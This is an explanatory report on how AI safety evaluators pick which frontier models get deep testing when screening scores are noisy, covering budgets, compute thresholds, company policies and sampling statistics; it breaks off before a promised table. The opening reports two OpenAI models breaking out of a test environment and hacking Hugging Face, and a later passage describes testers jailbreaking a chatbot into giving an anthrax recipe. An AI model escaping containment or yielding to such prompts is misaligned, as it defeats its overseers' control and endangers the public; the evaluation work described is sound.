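# Choosing which frontier AI models get deep safety evaluation when screening is noisy

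## Why evaluators must choose among models

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Some can help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, and some have acted in ways their developers did not intend. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Safety evaluation means testing a model for such capabilities and tendencies, preferably before release. Companies test their own models, and outside organizations, including government institutes, retest some of them.

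The tests differ greatly in the time and expertise they require. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) sorts them into tiers. The lowest is benchmarking, in which a program scores a model's results on a fixed set of questions or tasks. A higher tier is adversarial testing, in which specialists try to get the model to do what it should refuse to do, sometimes with extra software around the model or a view of its internal workings. Benchmarks are quicker and more standardised than adversarial tests, which have no settled method and take a lot of time and rare expertise.

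A New York Times report, republished in The Indian Express as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, describes testing at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). Four experts tried to get a chatbot to give instructions for making anthrax. When it declined, they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it produced a recipe. The same team needed about six hours to get past the safeguards on what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot.

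Because the costs differ so much, an evaluator can work in two stages. A *screen* is a cheap test or rule applied to many models to decide which may need deeper testing. One example is the rule in EU law based on how much computation went into training. The *threshold* is the value on the screen at or above which a model becomes a candidate. A *deep evaluation* is a costly investigation of one model's dangerous capabilities or behaviour, requiring expert time, long runs and extensive access. A *slot* is one deep evaluation that the budget can cover. If there are more candidates than slots, the evaluator must choose among them. *Ranking* gives the slots to the candidates with the highest scores, or with the highest estimated value of testing. A *lottery* gives every candidate the same chance. Nobody appears to have published a trial of the two rules on AI models, so the case for either rests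 on reasoning and on experience in other fields, chiefly peer review and government inspection.

### A small example

Suppose an evaluator screens twelve models with an automated test of hacking skill, scored from 0 to 100. The threshold for deep evaluation is 60, and the budget covers two deep evaluations. Five models pass: A with 78, B with 71, C with 68, D with 66 and E with 63. Choosing by rank selects A and B. A lottery gives each of the five a 40 percent chance, so A, the most worrying model, has a 60 percent chance of missing deep evaluation.

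Noise weakens that argument for ranking, which would be strong if the scores were exact. *Noise* is random error that makes a model's score differ from the quantity it is meant to measure, so the same model might score four points higher tomorrow. Suppose the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 points, independently for each model, and the evaluator knows nothing else about the models. The difference between two scores then has a standard deviation of 5 × √2, or about 7.1 points. A leads E by 15 points, so the probability that A is the better hacker is about 98 percent. B leads C by only 3 points, so the probability that B is better is about 66 percent, which leaves roughly one chance in three that C should have had the second slot instead. Running the screen four times on each model and averaging the scores would halve the noise and cut that risk to about one in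 five, but quadruple the cost of screening.

*Bias* is error that consistently pushes the scores of some kinds of model in one direction. Suppose the screen runs every model inside software that suits one developer's products, which costs other developers' models 8 points. A model that deserved 65 then scores 57 and never becomes a candidate, so neither ranking the candidates nor holding a lottery among them can select it. Repeating the screen does not help, because the model loses the same 8 points each time.

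An evaluator with five slots for deep evaluation and five candidate models could test them all and ignore most of the selection problem. How close real evaluators are to that position depends on their resources and the number of models.

### What evaluators have to spend

The American government's testing body is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a division of the Commerce Department until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, a November 2026 Associated Press report published by ABC News. That figure has not changed for three fiscal years, according to FedScoop's July article *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A bill then before Congress would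 raise it to $20 million, though the bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the center needs closer to $100 million.

AISI is the richest of the public evaluators. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion piece from September 2026, puts its annual budget at about £66 million, and Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that the British government promised a further £120 million ($161 million) in October. In July, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* said AISI had almost six times the funding of the American centre and more than three times the staff. The Associated Press's funding ratio is somewhat higher. AISI had roughly 100 employees in May, which suggests that the American centre had about 30. The European Union's unit has 36 people, by Stan's count, and has been able to demand evaluations and access to models since 2 August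 2026.

These numbers are small next to Stein and colleagues' estimate. After comparing nine evaluation regimes in other industries, they concluded that a jurisdiction the size of the EU or the US might need hundreds of employees for evaluations, as nuclear safety and the life sciences do.

Most published evaluation costs are for benchmarks. The best-known figures come from *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL; Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), a project that tests AI agents, meaning models that act through tools such as a web browser or a command line. The project ran nine models on nine benchmarks, making 21,730 attempts at tasks for about $40,000, or less than $2 an attempt. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports a median cost of roughly $800 to run one agent on eight of those benchmarks.

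Costs vary widely around these averages. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a community article on Hugging Face, lists costs from $7.80 to $2,829 for running one agent on GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant tasks. PaperBench, where an agent must reproduce twenty machine-learning papers, costs about $9,500. These figures are for a single run. Eight repetitions of the whole HAL programme, enough to learn something about how reliably the agents perform, would cost around $320,000.

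The article argues that money now limits academic groups, AI safety institutes and journalists before technique does. That is easy to believe of a university group but less convincing for a government institute, since $320,000 is about 3 percent of even CAISSI's yearly budget. Fees for running models do not explain why such an institute can examine only a few of them closely. The figures also leave out staff costs, which make up most of the expense of a deep evaluation.

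### Staff, access and days

Testers are hard to hire. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress that government struggles to recruit people for testing and evaluation because they could easily earn more in the private sector, FedScoop reported. More funding for salaries would help, but slowly. A pathogen specialist who is busy with one model is unavailable for the next, and extra computing credits don't free up the specialist's time.

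Evaluators can lack access to models even when they have the staff and money to test them. AISI tests models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models until American authorities judged them secure. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reported that the policy was reversed the following month, though Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, conceded that a country relying on someone else's technology cannot count on such an outcome to last. While such a block is in place, it makes no difference how the evaluator ranks the affected models.

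Evaluations also differ in how much access the evaluator has to the model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send prompts and read the responses. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals and some ability to retrain the model on the evaluator's own data. White-box access gives full access to the internals. Deeper access can reveal dangerous capabilities that prompting misses, so two evaluation slots with the same price can yield quite different amounts of knowledge.

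Evaluators also have limited time. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. In three weeks or less, they write, evaluators can usually find the obvious vulnerabilities but lack the time to design new tests, build software suited to the model or repeat runs that failed. Longer evaluations tie up the developer's staff and may delay the release, and the model may change so much in the meantime that the version tested is not the one released.

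### How many models pass the thresholds

The best counts of models are for screens based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for models with "systemic risk". The AI Diffusion Framework, which the Biden administration issued in its last days, used 10^26.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many released models would exceed these thresholds. They projected the world's total computing power for AI, assigned part of it to training, and divided that part among large and small models in the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023. A thousand simulations gave the medians below, with 90 percent intervals in parentheses.

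| Models counted | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP, total by end of year | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP, total by end of year | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest training run, new that year | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

A fixed threshold catches more models every year, while one that moves with the largest training run catches about fifteen each year. When Kumar and Manning applied their method to 2020 through 2023, the true counts all fell inside the intervals, but the intervals are wide, so this was not a hard test. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a similar figure for 10^26 FLOP: around 30 models by the start of 2027, with 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one.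 Both forecasts draw on Epoch AI's database of notable models, so their agreement is weaker support than it would be if they used separate data. Neither counts the many modified versions that developers build on one base model, some of which may deserve their own test.

Actual counts are less complete. Epoch AI lists 33 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that it could not confidently rule out, but the list stops at models from about mid-2025. Developers often keep their training compute secret, so Epoch AI has to estimate it, in some cases from benchmark scores, with an average error of a factor of 2.2. An evaluator relying on public information would not know whether those 22 models were candidates.

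More recent evidence suggests a higher number but does not give an exact figure. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* reported in April 2026 that tens of models would probably cross the EU line in the coming months. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) roughly counted a broader group, the general-purpose models for which the AI Act requires a public summary of training data. It found 39 summaries and estimated that another 20 were missing.

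An annual count of new models understates how often an evaluator has to choose among them. An institute with a hundred employees could perhaps evaluate fifteen models a year if they arrived at even intervals, but several may arrive at once. Suppose an evaluator has two teams, each of which needs four weeks per model. Together they could evaluate up to 26 models a year. But if three developers offer four-week windows in the same month, one model will be released untested, even if both teams were idle the month before. The evaluator may have only days to decide which models to test.

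Outsiders can see little of how public evaluators choose which models to test. The accounts of AISI, CAISI and the EU unit cited here describe no rule for dividing slots among models, though one may exist. The list of tested models is also incomplete. *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, in The Indian Express, notes that when Narayan announced in October that AISI was evaluating the latest generation, he named Google's Gemini 4 Argon but not all the others. In the United States, Transformer reports, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments in June. Without a record of which models were considered and which were passed over, an outsider cannot tell whether an evaluator followed its screening results or tested whatever the companies made available.

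## The screens that decide which models get a closer look

Most current screens measure how much computation went into training a model or how well the model does on a quick test. Some evaluators also consider how many people will be able to use the model. The table lists the main screens and a scheme that researchers proposed in 2023.

| Screen | What it measures | Threshold | Who decides | What passing triggers |
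|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training compute | More than 10^25 FLOP | The developer reports, the European Commission rules on exceptions | A legal duty to evaluate the model and reduce its risks |
| EU Code of Practice | Results of lighter tests | Left to each developer | The developer | A broader or deeper assessment |
| Company safety policies | Automated test results, or growth in compute | Set by each company | The company | A fuller evaluation |
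| US Executive Order 14409 | Hacking skill on a classified benchmark | Secret | The Director of the National Security Agency | A request for early government access |
| UK institute's criteria (2024) | Estimated risk, from training compute and expected accessibility | None published | The institute | An evaluation, if the institute can get access |
| Consortium proposal (2023) | Scale of the model, plus other factors | Regularly updated | An international consortium | Continuous adversarial testing during training |

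### Training compute in the EU AI Act

Training compute appeals to regulators because a developer can calculate it before the model exists. It is also a rough guide to capability, since larger models trained on more data have tended to be more capable. A common approximation is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the word fragments in its training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU threshold. With 20 trillion tokens it takes 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and crosses the line, though a third more text is unlikely to turn a harmless model into a dangerous one.

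A model that crosses the threshold is legally presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" and therefore to pose systemic risk. Under Articles 51 and 52 of the Act, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, which the Commission can accept or reject. The Commission can also designate a model that used less compute as posing systemic risk, on grounds such as benchmark results or the number of users, for instance after a warning from its scientific panel.

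Most of the work falls on the developers of these models, who must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and reduce the systemic risks they find. The EU's own team can evaluate a model under Article 92 when the developer's information is insufficient or when the team wants to investigate a systemic risk. The team must still decide which of the many models above the threshold to examine first.

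### Capable models that use little compute

A small model can become capable in ways that a count of training operations does not capture. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) collected benchmark results for more than 5,000 openly available language models and averaged each model's scores on six tests. The model size needed to average 35 percent fell about tenfold in a year. The paper classes models with fewer than 30 billion parameters as low-compute. By the approximation above, such a model stays under the EU threshold unless its developer trains it on more than about 56 trillion tokens.

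Puri attributes the trend partly to software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps, and to extra computation when the model is used. Developers have also learned to store parameters at lower precision, so that a model fits on a cheaper machine. These methods add little or nothing to total training compute.

To see what malicious users could do with small models, Puri simulated the computing power needed to repeat past cases of disinformation, voice-cloning fraud, deepfakes and spear-phishing (deceptive messages tailored to their victims). Ten Nvidia V100s, older chips available on eBay, would provide more computing power than the upper estimate for any of these campaigns. All ten would cost a few thousand dollars.

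These simulations show that the hardware is cheap, but they are weaker evidence that small models should get scarce slots for deep evaluation. Puri concedes that developers may have tuned models to the benchmarks, and that nobody has fully proved that models of this size could carry out the campaigns. Fraud and disinformation are also different hazards from biological weapons and serious cyberattacks, which are the focus of much deep evaluation. An average score on general benchmarks cannot show whether small models are becoming dangerous in those two areas.

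Lowering the compute limits enough to stop the campaigns would also obstruct a great deal of harmless work. Puri profiled ordinary jobs such as predicting protein structures and transcribing customer calls, and each needed more compute than any of the simulated campaigns. An evaluator would do better to add a second way for models to become candidates, based on test results or expert warnings. The Commission's power to designate smaller models is one example, but it helps only if someone notices the model in time.

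### Starting with lighter tests

Lighter tests can also determine how closely a developer must examine a model already covered by the EU rules. Developers that sign the Code of Practice agree to run "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests, at trigger points they define themselves. A trigger might be a set amount of time or additional training compute. Depending on the results, the developer must broaden or deepen its assessment, or carry out a full one. The developer must do a full assessment before putting the model on the EU market in any case, so the lighter tests matter most during development and after release.

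EU law also limits how burdensome a required evaluation may be, because public measures must be proportionate to their aims. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues consider how to apply that principle to AI in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026). Several of them work at the European Commission's AI Office, though they write in a personal capacity. Their analysis follows EU law's three conditions, which require a measure to be suitable, necessary and balanced.

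An evaluation is *suitable* if it gives enough information about the risk in question. Mougan and colleagues look for tasks that resemble real conditions and bear on a specific route to harm, and for methods that meet the standards of measurement science. The test must also be sensitive to changes in performance. If every model scores close to zero or 100 percent, it is hard to tell them apart.

An evaluation is *necessary* if no other evaluation gives at least as much information for a smaller burden. The burden includes money, computing and staff time, and intrusion, such as access to sensitive parts of the model. Suppose test P takes a developer two days and scores 40 points on an agreed scale of informativeness, test Q takes five days and scores 60, and test R takes six days and scores 55. R is not necessary, because Q gives more information in less time. P and Q are both necessary, because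 Q gives more information than P but takes longer.

*Balancing* means choosing between survivors such as P and Q. Mougan and colleagues propose that the regulator consider the model's estimated risk, the confidence in that estimate and the developer's capacity to bear the burden. If nobody has estimated the risk yet, they suggest using early signs such as the training data, the development methods and the planned scale of deployment. They admit that the final choice requires a value judgement, because there is no formula for weighing information against burden.

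Their example concerns a criminal who uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. Three existing evaluations test for this:

- HonestCyberEval gives the model the specific segments of code in which researchers have planted flaws. It needs little setup and costs little per run.
- BountyBench comes closer to the conditions in which security experts work and covers more stages of an attack. The tester has to set up and coordinate several systems.
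- CyberGym has a larger and more varied collection of flaws, which makes its results more realistic and statistically firmer. It appears to be the most expensive of the three.

A regulator could start by requiring HonestCyberEval and ask for BountyBench or CyberGym only if signs of higher risk appeared. A model that clearly fails after the tester has pointed it to the faulty code is unlikely to find such flaws unaided, so a failure can justify stopping. Success justifies further testing but is only a weak sign of danger, because a real attacker would have to find the right code first. But a failure may result from poor prompts or unsuitable software, so Mougan and colleagues require it to be convincing and unambiguous.

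Screening tests can also become outdated quickly. Britain's AI Safety Institute (2024), now the AI Security Institute, gave language models released between 2021 and 2023 a set of 101 microbiology questions. Accuracy rose from about 5 percent to 60 percent in two years. Once every new model scores high enough on such a test to move on to the next stage, the screen no longer saves any work.

Mougan and colleagues compare the three cyber evaluations by their design. They give no model results or cost figures, and they do not specify how much information a suitable evaluation must provide. Their method helps a regulator decide how thoroughly to test a given model, but they did not design it to choose between models from different developers.

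### Company safety policies

The leading developers have written similar steps into their own policies. They revise these documents often, so a trigger in one version may be missing from the next.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 combined automated tests, which it called "scalable evaluations", with "deep dives" such as adversarial testing by experts or laboratory studies. The company set an indicative threshold for each automated test in advance. An internal Safety Advisory Group then reviewed the results and could recommend a deep dive if it was unsure whether the model had reached a dangerous level of capability.

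Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 required a comprehensive assessment when a model had four times the effective compute of the last fully assessed model, or when six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques had accumulated since that assessment. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better training methods, so a method that doubles efficiency counts as a doubling of compute. Two successive doublings would therefore trigger an assessment, even though neither would alone.

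Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, set similar intervals. The company aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. It planned "early warning evaluations" to flag a model before it reached a critical level.

Unlike a fixed figure such as 10^25 FLOP, triggers based on growth keep pace with a company's newest models. But they compare each model with its own predecessors, so they give an outside evaluator no common scale for comparing an OpenAI model with one from Anthropic. Each company also sets its own threshold, runs the test and interprets the result, and a company in a hurry to release a product has a reason to interpret a borderline score in its own favor.

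### The classified American benchmark

The American government has chosen to test models' capabilities directly, but only in hacking. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, makes that decision in consultation with White House and cybersecurity officials.

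Developers can ask the government to determine whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the government asks for access to it for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to "other trusted partners". These partners are organizations that receive the model early, for example to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. The order expressly rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence or pre-clearance requirement.

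Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) described the arrangement as access 30 days before a model goes to any other organization, but the order sets 30 days as the maximum. The report quoted David Sacks, a former White House adviser, who wrote that the framework would apply to a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities" and not to incremental versions. Sacks said that an earlier draft had allowed 90 days, and that lawyers had told him the 30 were calendar days. That is about 21 working days, close to the 20 that the EU's Code treats as appropriate for most evaluations. The order lists no tests for officials to run in that time, so a designation allows a deep evaluation but does not require one.

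The framework that should fill in such details is not public. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported that the White House announced on 3 August that the framework was final, but did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or a start date. CBS News (2026) reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished. It remained unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, listed the models it covers among the unknowns. No release appears to have followed by early December. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that the big companies had read the rules, while open-source developers were largely left out of the preview.

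There is a reasonable case for keeping test questions secret, because a developer that knows them can train its model to do well on them, or to do badly and avoid designation. The AI Safety Institute kept the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation. But secrecy also hides mistakes. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch errors. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards, while government agencies keep the final decision.

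The government could answer part of this objection without revealing any questions. It could publish the kinds of skill the benchmark covers, how often repeated runs agree, and how many models it has screened and designated. Outsiders could then judge whether the screen selects a few unusual models or nearly all of them.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies other possible gaps, including that major developers might decline to take part, officials might define covered models too narrowly, or the review might be too short to reveal the risks. It is unclear how free developers are to decline. The same briefing mentions that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, and Conner calls the new system "de facto" licensing. Even if developers take part, a model that is mediocre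 at hacking but unusually helpful with pathogens could fall below the threshold.

### Selection by estimated risk

Britain's AI Safety Institute said publicly in February 2024 that it could not evaluate every released model, so it chose models based on the estimated risk that they had harmful capabilities. It estimated this risk from inputs such as training compute and expected accessibility, which it called proxies, and said it intended to develop more rigorous estimates.

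Accessibility matters separately from compute. If a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone can download them and try to remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. If the model runs only on the developer's own servers, the developer can add protections later or shut it down. The institute said it would consider both open and closed models, but it did not say how it would weigh accessibility against compute. It is therefore unclear whether it would test a closed model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP before an open one trained with 2 × 10^25. The criteria may also have changed since 2024, when the institute had about two dozen researchers.

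The institute's automated question sets were broad but shallow, and its experts also used the results to decide which capabilities to probe more deeply. A model with a surprising chemistry score could therefore go to a chemist rather than get a general inspection. This is a good reason to keep separate scores for each subject, since a single average would hide a surprising result in one subject.

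*An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, 2023) proposed a more centralized approach before any of these government screens took effect. Developers would apply to an international consortium before training an advanced model. The consortium would classify the planned model as "frontier" or "fringe", mainly by its scale, including training compute, and would regularly update the standard.

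Frontier models would undergo repeated adversarial testing during training, because they might develop unforeseen dangerous capabilities. Fringe models would face equally rigorous evaluations, but evaluators would not have to search for unknown dangers. The scheme borrowed from the safety levels in Anthropic's 2023 policy, under which the company tested models at one level for warning signs of the next. When a new level emerged, models on the scale of the previous frontier would become fringe models.

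This arrangement would reserve the most skilled evaluators for frontier models and perhaps leave some fringe testing to automated systems. The moving boundary would also help control the workload, much as a threshold tied to the largest training run does in Kumar and Manning's forecast.

The proposal shares the main weakness of the EU threshold. A small model with an unexpected ability would count as fringe, and its evaluators would look for dangers they already knew about. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also foresaw that frontier models might outnumber qualified evaluators. They suggested bringing in academics and expected the cost of computing to limit the number of developers. These might ease a shortage, but they wouldn't determine which model had to wait.

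### Choosing among models that pass

A threshold reduces a measurement to a yes or a no, and different screens may rank different models first for testing. Suppose an evaluator can test only one of three models in depth. Model F used 8 × 10^25 FLOP and will run only on its developer's servers. Model G used 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and its developer plans to publish the parameters. Model H used only 6 × 10^24 FLOP but did best on a hacking test.

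Under the EU presumption, F and G become candidates and H does not. An evaluator would pick F when ranking by compute, G when ranking by accessibility, and H when ranking by hacking skill. Even if all three measurements are accurate, the evaluator still has to decide how much each property matters, and none of the published thresholds specifies this.

Even a single screen gives limited guidance on which models to evaluate first. F used four times as much compute as G, but that does not make it four times as dangerous. If both models pass HonestCyberEval, the higher score may mainly reflect skill at exploiting flaws whose locations the test provides. Mougan and colleagues treat success on that test as a reason to investigate further, which is a much weaker claim than that the top-scoring model is the most dangerous.

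An evaluator can preserve some useful information by recording more than whether each model passed. The file for each model should contain its raw score on every screen, the version of each test, the date, and the reason the model became a candidate. The evaluator should also keep files on models that fell just short, because H would otherwise be missing from the record before anyone compared it with F and G.

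## Measuring how far a screening score can be trusted

Before using raw scores to choose between models, an evaluator needs to know how wrong those scores may be. A simple way to describe the errors is

score = true risk + bias + noise.

A model's true risk is what a deep evaluation would find, expressed on the screen's scale. When the evaluator repeats the screen, only the noise changes.

### Repeatability and validity

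*Repeatability* is how closely scores agree when someone runs the same screen twice on the same models. *Validity* is the correlation between screening scores and what deep evaluation would find. A validity of 1 means the risk found by deep evaluation would rise in an exact straight line with the screening score, and 0 means the two have no linear relationship.

Suppose that, across many models, true risk, bias and noise are independent and have standard deviations of 10, 9 and 5 points. The variance of the screening score is then 100 + 81 + 25 = 206. Two runs of the screen share true risk and bias, so the correlation between them is 181/206, or 0.88. Validity, the correlation between the score and true risk, is lower, at 10/√206, or 0.70.

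Now suppose the evaluator runs the screen four times and averages the results. The noise variance falls from 25 to about 6, and repeatability rises to 0.97, but validity only reaches 0.73. More runs could not raise validity above 0.74, because averaging does not remove the bias. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) makes the same point about benchmarks, which can give the same score every time while leaving out much of what they are supposed to measure.

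### Missed dangers and false alarms

A *false negative* is a dangerous model that scores below the threshold. A *false positive* is a model that reaches the threshold although deep evaluation finds no serious danger. Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives.

Evaluators find a screen's false positives in their normal work, because they examine the models it flags. To find false negatives, they must also examine some models it didn't flag, preferably a random sample. Suppose a screen flags 20 of 100 models, and deep evaluation finds that 8 of the 20 are dangerous. The evaluators also test 10 of the 80 unflagged models, chosen at random, and find one that is dangerous. That suggests about 8 of the 80 are dangerous, so the screen missed roughly half of the estimated 16 dangerous models. It also flagged 12 of the estimated 84 harmless models, a false-positive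 rate of about 14 percent.

The estimate of how many dangerous models the screen missed is very rough. With one dangerous model in a sample of ten, a 95 percent interval for the number of dangerous models among the 80 runs from 1 to 34. The screen may therefore have missed between 11 and 81 percent of the dangerous models. Even if all ten had been harmless, nearly 20 of the 80 could still have been dangerous.

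Evaluators should report the two error rates separately, because a combined figure can make a useless test look good. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han et al., 2026) gives an example from R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model reads 571 records of AI agents at work and judges which are unsafe. Its main metric, F1, combines the share of unsafe records the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are correct. About 53 percent of the records are unsafe, so a model that always answers "unsafe" gets an F1 of 0.69. Five of the 21 models tested scored lower than that, though all of them could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent. OpenAI's o3-mini recognized 97 percent of the safe records and scored only 0.70.

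### Too few samples

A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. If it gives a dangerous answer with probability p, independently on each attempt, the chance of seeing no failure in N attempts is

(1 − p)^N.

If a model gives a dangerous answer with probability p = 0.01 on each attempt, the chance of seeing none is 0.99^5, or 95 percent, in five attempts and 0.99^150, or 22 percent, in 150. An attacker who can keep asking will eventually get the dangerous answer, but a test with five samples will nearly always miss it. An evaluator would need about 300 samples for a 95 percent chance of seeing it. Five clean answers are weak evidence of safety, since they are compatible at the 95 percent level with a failure rate as high as 45 percent. After 150 clean answers, that upper limit is about 2 percent. AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes software that requires extra data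 when the estimated success rate is below 1 percent, because one rare success may be what the evaluator is looking for.

A score also depends on which questions are chosen. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this *data noise*, and uses *prediction noise* for the variation in a model's answers to the same question. One of the paper's examples is HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. If two models each solve about half of them and their results are treated as unrelated, their scores must differ by about 11 percentage points to be distinguishable at the usual 5 percent significance level. Comparing the models problem by problem, and averaging several answers to each problem, reduces the required gap to between 2 and 4 points.

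Repeating a screen on the same questions reduces prediction noise but not data noise. In the twelve-model example, four runs halved the noise from 5 points to 2.5, which assumes all of it was prediction noise. If prediction noise were 4 points and data noise 3 (4² + 3² = 5²), four runs would reduce the total only to about 3.6. Averaging repeated runs is still worthwhile, because Wang found that prediction noise was usually the larger of the two when comparing models.

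Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling*, measured how much a ranking changes when a test is short. They had 20 models answer every question in four 30-question mathematics competitions 80 times. They compared rankings based on one answer per question with the ranking by average accuracy over all 80, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one reverses the other. The best ranking methods averaged between 0.78 and 0.86, depending on the competition. With 20 models, a tau of 0.8 means that about 19 of the 190 possible pairs are in the opposite order.

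Even here, consistency did not guarantee accuracy. When Hariri and colleagues pooled the four competitions, a voting method called Nanson's rule best reproduced its own final ranking from single answers, with a tau of 0.89, but its tau with the ranking by average accuracy was only 0.81.

### Finding failures that a short test misses

*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) tests how many failures go unseen when a model answers each prompt only five times, and whether an evaluator can predict which prompts to check for them. Two small open models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B, answered each of the 5,694 prompts in AIRBench, a safety benchmark, five times and then, in a separate run, 150 times. Another language model judged whether each answer was a failure, for example because it gave harmful guidance.

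In the short run, with five samples per prompt, Qwen failed on 771 prompts and showed no failures on the other 4,923. The long run found failures on 790 of those 4,923, or 16 percent. Yet the share of unsafe answers hardly changed, from 7.50 percent in the short run to 7.54 percent in the long one. Five samples per prompt were enough to estimate how often Qwen failed overall, but far too few to find all the prompts on which it could fail. Gemma failed less often. It showed no failures on 5,610 prompts in the short run, and the long run found failures on 214 of them, or 3.8 percent.

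Broadwater and Broadwater then trained a program on the short-run results to predict failures from the wording and meaning of the prompts. To score each prompt, the program used only what it had learned from prompts with different intents, and it had no access to the long-run results. Among the top-ranked tenth of Qwen's apparently clean prompts, 201 of 493 (41 percent) had hidden failures, which is 2.54 times the rate expected from random selection (95 percent interval 2.30 to 2.81). For Gemma, the ratio was 1.87 (95 percent interval 1.34 to 2.36).

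A simpler method, ranking prompts by their similarity to the five nearest prompts that had already failed, did nearly as well, with 2.40 times the yield of random selection for Qwen and 1.68 times for Gemma. Ranking the longest prompts first gave 1.64 times the random yield for Gemma but only 0.82 times for Qwen. An evaluator should therefore check a ranking rule on each model before relying on it.

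A second benchmark, StrongREJECT, contained too few hidden failures for a firm result. Broadwater and Broadwater compared five answers with 25 on each of its 313 prompts, using only Qwen. Without a safety instruction, the top tenth contained 3 of the 21 hidden failures, or 1.41 times the random yield. With the instruction, it contained one of only two hidden failures.

This experiment ranks prompts within one model, so it does not show that a quick test can rank different models by danger. The program had thousands of prompts to learn from, including hundreds that had failed, whereas an evaluator choosing among fifteen candidate models has only fifteen cases. Even with all that data, the top-ranked tenth of prompts contained only a quarter of Qwen's hidden failures, so a low rank did not rule out failure.

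The longer test is also fallible, since its automated judge agreed with a human on only 80 percent of 200 answers. If the judge wrongly flags just one harmless answer out of 150, that creates a "hidden failure", so the count of 790 could be too high. The judge also missed about a quarter of the answers that the human considered failures, which lowers the count.

### Token budgets that are too small

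An evaluator usually limits how many tokens a model may use on a task. If the model reaches the limit before finishing, it gets the same score as a model that could never have finished. Researchers at AISI studied this problem in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). They tested six models that Anthropic and OpenAI had released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. Each model made five attempts at every task without feedback and five more with feedback, in which the software scored each answer. In both cases, the model could submit further answers.

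The table shows the average gain when the researchers raised the budget from the usual level, or the top of the usual range, to a much higher one.

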